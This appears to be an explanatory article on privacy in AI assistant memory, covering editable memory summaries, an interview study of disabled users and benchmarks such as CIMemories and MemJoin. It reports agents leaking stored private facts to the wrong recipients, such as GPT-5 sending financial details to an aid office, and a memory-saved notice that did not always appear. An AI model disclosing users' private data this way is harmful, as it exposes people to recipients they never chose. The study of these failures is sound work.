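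Since November 2026, users have been able to edit Gemini's summary of what it remembers about them, which makes a mistake such as "loves golf" much easier to find. But deleting a line from the summary doesn't delete the email it came from, and an agent that can still search the mailbox may find the same fact again. Users also need to know that there is something to review, but when Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT, its "memory updated" notice didn't appear every time it saved something.

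### What people want an agent to remember

Disabled people have particular reasons both to want an assistant with a memory and to worry about one. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States, most of them experienced users of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Participants tended to tell an assistant what they needed without mentioning a diagnosis. For example, someone might ask for wheelchair-accessible date ideas or a description worded for a blind person. Participants mostly shared a diagnosis only when they asked medical questions or expected the assistant to learn something useful from it. Similarly, in the handrail example, the landlord needs to know about the stairs but not the surgery.

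Memory saved disabled participants from repeatedly explaining their needs, but it also brought disability information into conversations where it didn't belong. The first author, who is also disabled, told participants about an assistant that kept inserting a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails.

Participants thought about both the assistant, which doesn't judge them, and the company that holds the data. Some disclosed more to an assistant than they would to a person and others less, depending on which of the two recipients they had in mind. Taheri and colleagues cite an American Foundation for the Blind survey in which 60% of respondents would prefer an AI to a human for reading sensitive documents if the AI neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI if the images went to a technology company.

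They wanted to control where the assistant uses a fact, who can access it, how long it lasts and where it came from. They were less keen on deciding about each statement as they made it, and four of the eight who discussed a switch for doing so declined it. That seems sensible, since memory is useful partly because it spares users questions, and a switch for every statement would give them new ones to answer. Twelve people can't represent disabled users in general, let alone everyone. But a setting such as "use this for travel and restaurants, never in messages to other people" would suit many users, and none of the controls described above quite provides it.

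### How much the agent needs to see

On iPrefBench, the 50 most relevant events were as useful to an agent as a log of more than 3,000. If this holds more widely, it is hard to justify showing the model the full log for every simple request, such as a restaurant booking.

In CIMemories, Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the needed facts the same and added more facts that the model should withhold. Leaks rose steadily, while completeness stayed flat. In MemJoin, all six memory systems also disclosed more secrets when the model received the whole memory than when it received at most five selected records.

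The agent has to hold or search all 3,000 events to find the 50 relevant ones, so the user still bears the risk that someone steals or sells the data. But the model that writes the email doesn't need to see every event. A search program on the user's phone or a protected server can go through them all and pass only a few records to that model. The landlord is then much less likely to hear about the operation, because the model writing to him may never have seen it.

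Narrow access also has a drawback, because a search can leave out something important, such as a user's nut allergy when they ask for macarons. In MemJoin, giving the model only the best record eliminated disclosures for both systems tested, but the share of tasks completed fell from 20.1% to 13.2% with one and from 18.1% to 16.0% with the other.

A small selection of data isn't necessarily safe, either. Searches select for relevance, and the financial details that GPT-5 wrongly sent to the aid office were relevant to money. LeadDev describes a study of workplace agents in which leading models violated privacy norms at rates of 16% to 51%. Pointing the agent to the relevant documents nearly doubled the violation rate and made it convey less of the essential information.

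So an agent has to select records by recipient as well as by topic. In MemJoin, a second model, given what each task permitted, checked the answers before release and removed nearly all the disclosures. An agent could use a similar check to choose records before it writes, and ask the user about unclear cases. For example, however much of the user's data it can access, it would still need to ask whether to tell their landlord about an operation, unless the user had already answered that question.
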